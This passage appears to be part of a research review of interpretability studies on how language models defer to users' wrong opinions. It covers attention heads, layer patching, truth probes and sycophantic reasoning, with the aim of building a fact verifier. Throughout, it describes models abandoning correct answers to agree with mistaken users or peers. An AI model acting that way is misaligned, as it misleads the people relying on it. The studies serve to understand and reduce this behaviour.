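Chen and colleagues studied the same model on MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering. At least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed their option-swapping check. The logit lens results were similar to the earlier ones. All four options stayed near 25% probability through layer 16. From layer 17, the probability of the correct answer rose in the neutral run, while that of the user's answer rose in the opinion run.

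Patching alone could not show whether a layer handles the opinion or simply picks an answer, because the opinion changes both. The researchers added a control with no opinion. Suppose the correct answer is "(D) Helium" and the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen. A model that defers changes its answer from D to B. In the control, helium and hydrogen swap letters, so a model that answers correctly also changes from D to B. A layer that only picks the answer should matter in both cases, while a layer that carries the opinion should matter only when the user states one.

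In the control, replacing the last token's vector with the one from the neutral run had almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 on. When the prompt included the opinion, the same replacement began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. Chen and colleagues call the step at about layer 12 opinion registration and the one starting at layer 17 answer retrieval. The effect at layer 12 is only partial, probably because later layers can still copy the opinion back in from earlier tokens.

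A toy model whose vectors have two numbers each shows why the lens misses the first step. The model's final step uses only the first number, giving B if it is positive and D if it is negative. By layer 12 the opinion has changed only the second number, so the vector is (0, 0) with the neutral prompt and (0, 3) with the opinion. Layer 17 then subtracts 2 from the first number, which favours the correct answer D, and adds the second number to the first. The first number ends at −2 in the neutral run, so the model answers D, and at 1 in the opinion run, so it answers B.

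At layer 12 the lens gives 0 in both runs, but replacing (0, 3) with (0, 0) there restores the answer D. With the lens, the opinion seems to act at layer 17, although it arrived at layer 12. The lens also never shows a preference for D in the opinion run, even though layer 17 computed the −2 that favours D. A model could therefore hold information about the correct answer even when its curve is as flat as the one Wang and colleagues found.

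Chen and colleagues next patched the attention heads one at a time. Up to layer 16, mostly different heads mattered when the user stated an opinion than in the control (the effects had a correlation of 0.26). From layer 17, the same heads mattered in both (0.85). The researchers call the early group opinion heads and the late group answer retrieval heads. Classifiers trained on the output of the opinion heads could identify the option the user had named but were poor at identifying the correct one. The output of the retrieval heads indicated whichever answer the model was about to give.

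In Llama, restoring the neutral output of four opinion heads cut agreement from 100% to 13.5% on the questions where the model had deferred. Ablating a single head, which means setting its output to zero, raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered neutral accuracy by at most 6. Ablating a few together removed most of the sycophantic agreement. The opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where the best single ablation raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by 16 and 18 points.

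These heads respond to the answer the user chose, not just to its letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the model answered in its own words, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. When moved to an unrelated question, their output promoted the original user's answer only about a fifth as strongly as a retrieval head's output did. Chen and colleagues conclude that an opinion head mainly carries a pointer, which later layers use to look up the user's choice. On this account, the information added to the vector at layer 12 is closer to a record of which answer the user picked than to a judgment that the answer is true.

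The base model, which had no training to follow instructions, already had most of these heads. It shared seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads with the instruction-tuned model. Further training left the retrieval heads almost unchanged, but the instruction-tuned model's top opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Training to please raters may therefore have amplified a tendency the model had already learned from text.

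"Are you sure?" works differently because it contains no answer for the heads to point to. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the correct answer from the model's first turn, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it. The older explanation, suppression of a known answer, fits better here. However, the heads may only be tracking the model's first answer, since that answer was always correct in this experiment.

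Other studies point to layer 17. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used persuasive passages instead of bare opinions and found that the attention head with the largest effect in a Llama-3 model was in that layer. Joswin and colleagues used the lens to find where the physician's answer permanently overtakes the correct one, which was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues found that answers first become readable at the same layers. Layers 14 to 18 also stand out in work on peer pressure.

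| Event in Llama | Method | Layer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion begins to affect the answer through the last token | Patching | About 12 | Chen and colleagues |
| An answer becomes readable | Lens and patching | 17 | Chen and colleagues |
| The head with the largest effect acts | Patching | 17 | Sun and colleagues |
| The physician's answer overtakes the correct one | Lens | 17 | Joswin and colleagues |
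| The user's answer dominates | Lens | About 19 | Wang and colleagues |
| Word probabilities diverge sharply | Lens | About 23 | Wang and colleagues |

Some researchers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so differences of a single layer mean little.

### Attention heads or a single matrix

Most of these studies attribute the effect to attention heads. Sun and colleagues tested every head and every MLP (multilayer perceptron, the small per-token network in each layer) in models from four families by replacing its output with the output from a run without the persuasive passage. Replacing the outputs of a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the correct answer, and replacing MLP outputs restored little.

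The main head in Llama copies whichever option it attends to, so the passage can change the answer by changing which option that is. Restoring only the head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output. The attention pattern depends mainly on one direction in the activations of the option tokens. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the passage and write a signal along this direction to those tokens.

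Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, detected signs of sycophancy in the residual stream and the MLPs as well as in the attention heads, but they changed the model's behaviour most effectively through a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, also points to attention heads, specifically ones involved in both sycophancy and lying.

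Noël's *Belief Without Justification* instead locates sycophancy in the input directions that a single MLP weight matrix stretches most. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on neutral inputs. The edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B, where sycophancy was spread across many directions, as Noël had predicted from the weights.

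A companion paper, Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, also identifies the layer from the weights alone, and warns that strong edits damage other abilities. *A Few Bad Neurons* also implicates the MLPs, and describes reducing sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models by retraining only the 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted it.

The two sets of results can both be right. Only attention heads can carry an opinion from earlier in the prompt to the last token, but an MLP may still determine how strongly the model acts on it. Patching identifies components whose output differs between the two prompts, so it can miss an MLP that deference depends on if its output is the same in both runs. Editing a weight matrix, by contrast, changes the model on every input, so it could alter the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the opinion.

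Redundancy may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested directions in activation space for different kinds of sycophancy. Adding them to neutral runs reproduced most of the change in behaviour, up to a score of 0.98, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. The model evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour. A verifier therefore cannot assume that deleting one component or direction will remove the user's opinion from the activations.

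### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

The experiments so far made the model answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, and each sentence becomes input for the next, so a stated opinion can influence the answer at many more points. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied this in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Adding "I think it's X" did not reliably sway such models, so the researchers wrote conversations in which the user revealed doubts or a personal stake before asking a school science question and suggesting a wrong answer. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, a looser standard than Chen and colleagues used.

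For each sentence in the model's reasoning, the researchers had the model finish its response 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the accuracy before it minus the accuracy after it. If 16 of 20 responses are correct before the sentence and 4 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They call a sentence that scores at least 0.5 a sycophantic anchor. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother came from a village destroyed by a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries produce tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion.

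In the Llama-based model, the researchers found 1,462 such anchors in 509 responses, or nearly three per response. Accuracy can fall by 50 percentage points only twice unless it recovers in between, so in some responses the model must have moved back towards the correct answer before moving away from it again.

Probes for sycophancy, rather than truth, were only 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. They reached 73% to 78% at the last token of the anchor sentence. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it in advance.

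This is compatible with models registering a stated opinion early. Every conversation in the dataset contained a wrong suggestion, so all the models may have registered one by the end of the prompt. The probe had the harder task of predicting whether the model would give in, which also depended on random sampling during the reasoning. The researchers considered only layers in the last quarter of the network for their probe, so they could have missed a signal in the middle layers. The probe's 68% accuracy on the smallest model also suggests that the prompt partly determines whether the model gives in.

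Part of the agreement can be detected from the written reasoning alone. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), a longer version of the study, compares the probes with a classifier that uses only the text. With a lower threshold for anchors, the probe was 92% accurate on the Llama-based model, against 77% for the text classifier. On Falcon-H1R-7B, the text classifier was more accurate, at 76% against 67% for the probe. Falcon combines attention with another mechanism for carrying information forward, and Duszenko suggests that the missing signal lies in that mechanism, which the probes did not cover.

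For fact verification, these results suggest reading a reasoning model's internal state before it starts to write. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, so even a short delay would expose the reading to them. However, an early reading comes before the model has worked through claims that need several steps. Duszenko and colleagues did not test truth probes, so we don't know how much an early reading would raise or lower accuracy.

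### Choosing a layer to read

Patching shows that Llama's last-token vector holds the stated opinion from about layer 12. The logit lens shows no trace of it even at layer 15, so a builder relying on that method might read the vector too late. Reading it before layer 12 may not work either. Poulis and colleagues found that, in the same model, probes fitted on affirmative claims ranked negated claims backwards as late as layer 10, and even one-step arithmetic was hard to read at layer 12. They tested claims without opinions, so the layers may not match exactly, but there may be few or no layers between the point where truth becomes readable and the point where the opinion arrives.

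Choosing which token to read offers better protection, since an opinion stated after the claim cannot affect the claim's own activations at any layer. An opinion stated before the claim can change them well before layer 17, as the persuasive passages did when they marked the answer options in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. However, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. A reading at the end of the claim would thus be unaffected by an opinion that comes later, even though an opinion in that position sways the verdict more.

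A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold both the user's choice and the model's own judgement, so an opinion that reaches the vector does not necessarily displace the truth value. A probe whose direction is perpendicular to the opinion's would give the same score with or without the opinion. Reading below layer 12 does not guarantee an undisturbed score, because even irrelevant words at the start of a prompt can rotate the truth direction. The layer studies identify which readings an opinion could disturb, but whether it does so depends on the probe. Testing this requires scoring the same claims at the same layer with and without the opinion.

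## Evidence that the model still registers the false claim

When a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations may contain no signal that the claim is false, or they may contain one that does not change the model's answer. Pandey calls the first possibility blind agreement and the second registered-but-overridden, and argues for the second from experiments on twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But a verifier has to read the truth value of each claim correctly even when the user's opinion contradicts it, and most of the experiments that support the existence of such a signal did not test that.

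### The same attention heads respond to false statements and mistaken users

Pandey wrote two sets of prompts from different questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In one set, a user proposes a right or wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges a plain statement as true or false. For each attention head, Pandey averaged the head's output at the last token of the prompt, separately for right and wrong answers. The head's importance is

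‖W(v⁺ − v⁻)‖,

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the two averages, W is the matrix that turns the head's output into its contribution to the residual stream, and the bars denote the length of a vector. If a head adds (3, 1) on average when the answer is wrong and (0, −3) when it is right, the difference is (3, 4) and the importance is 5.

Pandey then listed the most important heads for each set of prompts. Each list's length was the square root of the model's number of heads, rounded up, so two random lists would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the lists had 15 heads each and shared 13. Across models, the overlap ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

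Some of the shared heads may simply be active in every task. When Pandey replaced the true/false statements with another task that required judging correctness, Gemma-2-2B's lists still shared 13 heads. With a task that did not require it, they shared only five. Most of the overlap therefore depends on judging correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features that responded most to mistaken users, 41 were also among the top 100 for false statements, and 24 were among the top 100 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Part of the overlap in features therefore seems to come from evaluation in general.

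A head can contribute heavily to the residual stream without affecting the answer, so Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching in three of the smaller models. The two tasks shared ten of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for most of the layer-by-layer findings on stated opinions. Three is still more than expected by chance. Pandey also patched the connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, and the connections that mattered for one task mattered almost equally for the other, with correlations above 0.97.

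The rankings also compare mistaken users with correct ones, rather than runs in which the model accepted a user's mistake with runs in which it rejected one. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of mistaken users, so its averages mostly describe cases where its verdict was right. Qwen3-8B is more informative, because it agreed with every mistaken user in the held-out test and its lists still shared 25 of 34 heads. Its activations evidently differed between users' right and wrong answers even though its verdicts did not.

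### What happens without the shared heads

Setting the output of the 13 shared heads to zero raised Gemma-2-2B's agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same treatment lowered accuracy only slightly, from 68.5% to 67.5%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

Gemma can evidently judge a plain statement without these heads, so the information it uses must pass through other parts of the model. This helps a verifier, but it weakens Pandey's conclusion that sycophancy runs through the same heads that detect a false statement, because the model doesn't need those heads to call a statement false, even though they respond to false statements. An accuracy of 69% is also low when guessing gives 50%. Gemma probably did not know many of the answers, in which case some of its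 agreement with users was ignorance. The knowledge filter used by Vennemeyer and colleagues would have screened out those cases.

The results differed in other models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its accuracy on plain statements stayed at 50%, but that is chance level, so there was little accuracy to lose. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with their average output had no clear effect on agreement, which Pandey attributes to other heads performing the same function.

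For the largest models, Pandey relied more on removing a direction from the residual stream, the average difference between prompts with mistaken users and prompts with correct ones. This raised agreement with mistaken users from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B, and by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B. When these models resist, they apparently use a signal that the user is wrong, but this does not show that the signal is present when they give in. If removing the signal produces agreement, ordinary agreement could also occur because the signal is weak or missing on that question, which would be closer to blind agreement.

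Pandey's layer-by-layer results have the same limitation. Pandey used the logit lens to compare runs that ended in agreement with runs that ended in correct disagreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the groups peaked in a middle-to-late layer at more than twice its final size, and in Mistral-7B it peaked at nearly twice its final size. Pandey interprets this as a correct judgment that later layers override. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the difference was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a late override. A difference between groups also can't show that the runs ending in agreement ever favoured the correct answer.

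### Moving a probe from opinions to plain claims

A more direct test is whether a probe fitted on prompts with opinions also works on plain claims. Pandey trained a logistic regression on last-token activations from about 85% of the way through the network, using 100 prompts with mistaken users and 100 with correct ones. Pandey then applied the probe, without refitting, to 200 plain statements about other questions. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

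The Qwen3-8B result is the best evidence in Pandey's paper that a truth signal can remain in a model's activations even when the model agrees with a false claim. If the model agrees with nearly every user, a probe cannot separate mistaken users from correct ones by the verdict alone. It has to rely on something else in the activations that also separates false statements from true ones. However, the model might still lean more strongly towards "yes" when the user is right, so the probe could be detecting confidence in the verdict instead of a separate judgment about the claim.

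Pandey estimates that a monitor in real use would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms, and presents the signal as a research tool, not something to deploy. The transfer also runs in the less useful direction, because it would be more natural to train a verifier on neutral claims and then use it under pressure. Ying and colleagues found that factual probes transferred much less well to sycophantic answers.

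The prompts also limit the evidence, because the user endorses the proposed answer in every one. Suppose a claim's truth adds 2 to a probe's score and the user's endorsement adds 3.

| Claim about Australia's capital | User's opinion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (true) | It is true | 5 |
| Sydney (false) | It is true | 3 |
| Canberra (true) | It is false | 2 |
| Sydney (false) | It is false | 0 |

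If all users endorse their claims, as Pandey's did, the probe ranks Canberra above Sydney and its AUROC is 1. If all users are mistaken, they endorse Sydney, which scores 3, and deny Canberra, which scores 2. The AUROC is then 0, although the truth signal is just as strong. Pandey's results fit both a retained reading and an inverted one, depending on how much an endorsement moves the score. Prompts in which users deny true claims would distinguish the two.

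### Training changes agreement more than it changes the heads

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base model as the earlier Llama-3.1-70B but updated post-training. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the overlap between the lists of heads fell only from 57 of 72 to 51. Removing the mistaken-user direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. Pandey infers that the updated training left the signal in place and made it easier to access. A simpler explanation is that the newer model agreed less often to begin with, so its agreement had more room to rise.

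The shared heads also persisted in Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B that was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. The correlation between head importance for the two tasks hardly changed (0.846 and 0.848), so shared heads are a poor guide to how often a model will give in.

Pandey tested this in a more controlled way by training two models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of probes transferred from opinions to plain statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, within the margin of 0.05 that Pandey set in advance. Placebo training with shuffled preferences left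 the AUROC essentially unchanged. The result means less for Gemma because its probe was weak to begin with. That probe used an earlier layer than the one that scored 0.83.

### Shared heads that write in different directions

A head can take part in two tasks but produce different outputs in each. Cosine is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning the same, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Across six models, the most important heads had average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between their outputs for mistaken users and for false statements. A few of these heads had slightly negative cosines, the lowest being −0.27, so their outputs for the two tasks were closer to unrelated than to opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for the residual stream as a whole was 0.44, not far above the 0.38 that randomly shuffled labels exceeded only 5% of the time.

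Pandey also used claims with no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, agreeing or disagreeing with these claims involved many of the same heads as factual correctness, but the direction for agreement was almost perpendicular to the factual one, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. The factual signal is therefore not just a general tendency to agree. A verifier should also not expect a meaningful truth score for a matter of taste.

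Genadi and colleagues found much less overlap between truth and deference. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, and then objected with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. Shifting the activations of selected middle-layer heads away from a sycophancy direction cut these rates to 34.4% and 25.0%.

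In Gemma, Genadi and colleagues compared this direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and only 32% of the top 32 heads were the same for both. Steering along the truthful direction made the first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Genadi and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

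Pandey's main reply is that heads can overlap even where directions don't. This is sound, and the perpendicular direction for matters of taste is an example. Pandey also argues that ordinary probes fit peculiarities of each task, which leaves their directions nearly perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.1), while a difference of means isolates what the tasks share. The earlier four-claim example showed that the two methods can give different directions from the same data. However, Pandey says the AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B came from a difference of means, while the paper's appendix describes that probe as a logistic regression on the full residual stream. If the appendix is right, the 0.83 cannot support this explanation.

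Finally, Pandey replies that Genadi and colleagues compared prompts in different formats. That may well matter, though Pandey's own prompts for opinions and plain statements also differ in format. A more basic difference is in the labels, since Pandey's direction separates mistaken users from correct ones, while Genadi and colleagues' direction separates runs in which the model gave in from runs in which it did not. The two results would both be correct if the model represents a user's mistake in much the same way as a false statement, but something else determines whether it gives in.

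Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish agreement with a true claim (genuine agreement) from agreement with a false one (sycophantic agreement). They wrote dialogues in which a user makes a claim about arithmetic or a simple fact and the reply accepts or rejects it. They recorded the activations at the end of the reply and computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25. In layers 20 to 30, the directions separated genuine from sycophantic agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

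Two distinct directions need not mean two distinct mechanisms. Suppose the activations contain one component, A, for whether the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular one, T, for whether the user's claim is true. Genuine agreement then points along A + T and sycophantic agreement along A − T, and their cosine is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²).

A cosine of 0.99 means T is about 7% as long as A, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is about 93% as long. On this simple model, the two directions split only because the truth value grows stronger in the middle layers, as it does for plain claims. The truth value would then be readable even though both the user and the reply endorse the false claim.

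The weakness of this evidence is that the replies came from the dataset rather than from the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the model knew well, and on these it almost never agreed with a false claim without steering. The activations for sycophantic agreement were therefore recorded while the model read a false reply it would not have given. They show that the model can recognise an error in a reply supplied to it, which may be easier than recognising an error it has been persuaded to make.

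The researchers also steered Qwen3-30B on TruthfulQA questions, where it sided with users' misinformation in 49.8% of cases. Adding or subtracting the sycophantic direction changed this by 2.9 to 4.5 points and genuine agreement by at most 0.2. So sycophantic and genuine agreement can be adjusted separately to some extent in a model that gives in to users. The researchers did not report whether a truth reading stayed correct when the model gave in.

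### False claims that the question takes for granted

A user can also pass on a false claim without stating it as an opinion. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian text, on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood in five framings. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. The other framings led to fewer errors: four for an appeal to what everyone believes, three for an invented source, three for an openly stated false premise and one for a leading question.

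The comparison is imperfect because the other framings end by asking for the correct fact, while a presupposing question asks about something else. The large difference may come as much from what the model is asked to provide as from how the falsehood is presented. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. From 300 false premises, the researchers found 134 that the model corrected when they stood alone but not when they were part of a request to carry out a task.

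Davide and Collovà looked for the correct name inside Minerva with a Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that first estimates how the remaining layers would transform a vector. They read layers 19 to 29 and recorded the correct name's best rank among the model's 51,200 tokens. The name reached the top ten in 25 of the 29 errors, including all 18 with a presupposed falsehood. It reached the top five in 20 errors and ranked first in only five. With the ordinary logit lens, it reached the top ten in 21 errors.

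A high rank for the correct name is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems. If a question mentions the capital of France, "Paris" will probably rank high whichever city the model represents as the capital. Davide and Collovà themselves found the names of several competing painters when they decoded an early layer for a question about the Mona Lisa. The rank shows that the correct name is available, but a verifier must also identify which of the available names is correct.

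Removing the direction for the false name corrected 11 of the 25 answers, as judged by human annotators, and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. The correct name was evidently close enough behind the false one to become the answer once the false name's direction was removed. But the experimenters had to know which name was false before they could remove its direction, and a verifier would still have to find that out.

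A truth probe doesn't need this information. The researchers trained one on 64 other facts, using the same five framings and pairing each false premise with a true one. Its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 77% in layer 10. When the model had made an error, the probe flagged the falsehood in 18 of 29 cases. It also wrongly flagged four of 20 true premises. This comes closer than anything in Pandey's paper to testing whether individual falsehoods remain readable when the model has accepted them. Many do, but the probe missed 11 even though it had been trained on the same framings. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers, so a direction can carry information about truth without controlling the verdict.

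Real questions give similar results. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false presupposition. Logistic probes on the models' activations distinguished the two halves with scores of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the words scored 0.59. When asked directly whether the presuppositions held, four of the five models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43. The activations contained somewhat more information than the models' answers, but the advantage was small for most models.

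### A truth score from before the pressure

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to measure directly how far a model's replies depart from its internal judgment. They trained a probe on neutral prompts that asked whether a proposed answer was correct, using features from a sparse autoencoder. For each question, they computed

H = T − F.

T is the probe's score for the correct answer in the neutral prompt. F is the probe's average score over the explanation and verdict that the model writes after a user confidently asserts a wrong answer. Both are rescaled to be comparable. A high H is supposed to mean that the model represented the correct answer internally but argued against it.

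H predicted whether the model would side with the user, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.73. This does not show that the truth signal survived the user's pressure, because T comes from a separate prompt without any pressure. T would have the same value even if the user's opinion had removed that signal from the activations. T also covers only the correct answer, so a probe that rated every answer as true would still make the model appear to know the correct one.

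Shiromani and colleagues report how well each part works alone. Reversing the explanation score, so that a low value predicts agreement, shows which part is predictive. The table gives AUROC for predicting that the model sides with the user.

| Model | H | T alone | F alone | F reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

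In Gemma and Llama, the reversed explanation score predicts agreement better than the gap does, so subtracting it from a neutral measure of knowledge makes the prediction worse. In Qwen, no measure predicts agreement much better than chance. Fine-tuning the autoencoder raised the AUROC of H to 0.96 in Gemma-7B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B, but the researchers tuned it on examples from the same benchmark, specifically for the contrast between neutral and pressured prompts.

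In Gemma and Llama, a drop in the truth score thus predicts that the model will side with the user. Since F averages over text that the model has already written, the drop may only reflect an explanation that defends a false answer. Either way, the part of the measure taken under pressure changes with the verdict rather than staying stable.

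## Evidence that the probe's reading shifts with the verdict

One can fit a probe on neutral prompts, freeze it, and apply it to a pressured prompt before the model answers, which is a cleaner test than scoring text the model has already written. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found that the last-layer reading changed almost in step with the answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, factual truth probes applied to a 70B model's replies performed little better than chance when the model had switched to the user's answer.

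### The answer letter under peer pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo used 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on history, government and philosophy. They kept only questions on which the model gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 in a neutral prompt, so few of the later changes in its answers can be abandoned guesses. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe on the last token's activations to predict whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. They then froze the probes and added pressure towards one wrong answer, chosen in advance for each question.

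In some prompts, the user insisted on the wrong answer with extreme confidence. Others included short arguments for that answer, written by three language models. Chat models receive each message with a tag identifying its sender, so the researchers could place these arguments in the user's message, in the model's own earlier replies, or in the output of a tool. Guessing would give the probe 25% accuracy.

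| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Flip rate (%) | Final-layer probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed arguments, deliberately weak | 10.25 | 88.5 |
| Unnamed arguments, persuasive | 35.75 | 63.0 |
| Direct user assertion | 44.00 | 35.5 |
| Unanimous named models, in the user's message | 75.75 | 18.8 |
| Unanimous models, as the model's own replies | 97.75 | 1.5 |
| Unanimous models, as tool output | 98.00 | 0.8 |

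Accuracy far below 25% means that the probe picks a wrong letter on nearly every question, which is an inverted reading rather than an uncertain one. In every row except the direct user assertion, the flip rate and the accuracy add up to between 94% and just over 99%. A probe that repeated the model's answer would produce the same pattern.

For the direct user assertion, the case closest to ordinary fact-checking, the two figures add up to only 79.5%. The way flips were counted may explain the gap. Kumarappan and Mujoo count a flip when the activation at layer 25 is closer to the neutral average for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer. With a direct assertion, the wrong answer overtook the correct one in the logit lens only at about layer 27, so a count at layer 25 may miss some flips. Because flips are counted from activations, the table compares two readings of the activations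 rather than a reading and the model's stated answer. The output probabilities confirm that the answers also changed, since the three named models lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.76 on average.

A side experiment shows that a frozen classifier can mislead when the prompt format changes. The original prompts ended with "The correct answer is (". When the researchers removed this ending but kept the layer-25 classifier fitted on prompts that had it, the flip rate was between 43% and 49% for all 16 kinds of pressure. After they refitted the classifier on neutral prompts without the ending, flip rates ranged from 8%, when four models all argued for the correct answer, to 68%, when all four argued for the wrong one.

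### What the pressure changes inside the model

Activation patching located the effect in layers 14 to 18. Copying the last token's vector from the neutral run into the run with the three named models had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It restored 38% of the lost probability at layer 14, 87% at layer 16, and about 96% from layer 18 onwards. Attention carried the effect, and the MLPs' contribution was too small to detect. The effect occurred in the same range of layers in Mistral-7B.

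Part of this window is where the model picks its answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patching at layer 17 changed the answer even when the prompt contained no opinion. But most of the restoration that Kumarappan and Mujoo measured was already possible at layer 16. By that layer, the pressured and neutral vectors evidently differed in something that would decide the answer, even though the model had not yet represented the answer as a letter.

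To find out what differed, Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19. They took the 100 features that pressure had changed most and reset them to their values in neutral runs. The probability of the promoted wrong answer fell by 21.9 points. It fell by 15.6 points when they reset only features that pressure had weakened, and by 2.3 points when they reset only those it had strengthened. They conclude that pressure works mainly by suppressing features that are active in neutral runs, not by activating a separate mechanism for sycophancy.

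Undoing the suppression raised the correct answer's probability by only 3.5 points, and most of the probability taken from the promoted answer went to the other two wrong ones. Subtracting the average difference between pressured and neutral activations at layer 25 worked somewhat better, lowering the promoted answer's probability by 32.5 points and raising the correct answer's by 10.5. These results suggest that the correct answer may not remain intact under pressure. But many of the suppressed features respond to humanities questions in general rather than to correct answers, so restoring them may recover information about the topic but not the answer itself. The autoencoder test also covered only 50 questions.

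For the prompts with named models, a classifier on the layer 13 activations predicted in advance which questions would flip, with an AUROC of 0.82. Training on four kinds of pressure together raised this to 0.93, though some of the gain may come from recognising the kind of pressure, since some kinds flip nearly every question. A verifier could use these predictions to decide when to withhold a reading, even if it could not correct it.

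### A lost letter or a lost fact

A last-layer probe for the answer letter uses the same vector from which the model computes its own answer. In the neutral runs used to fit the probe, the correct letter was also the one the model was about to give. The inverted readings may therefore show only that the model changed its answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance reading alone does not show that truth was lost, because aliasing can also produce one.

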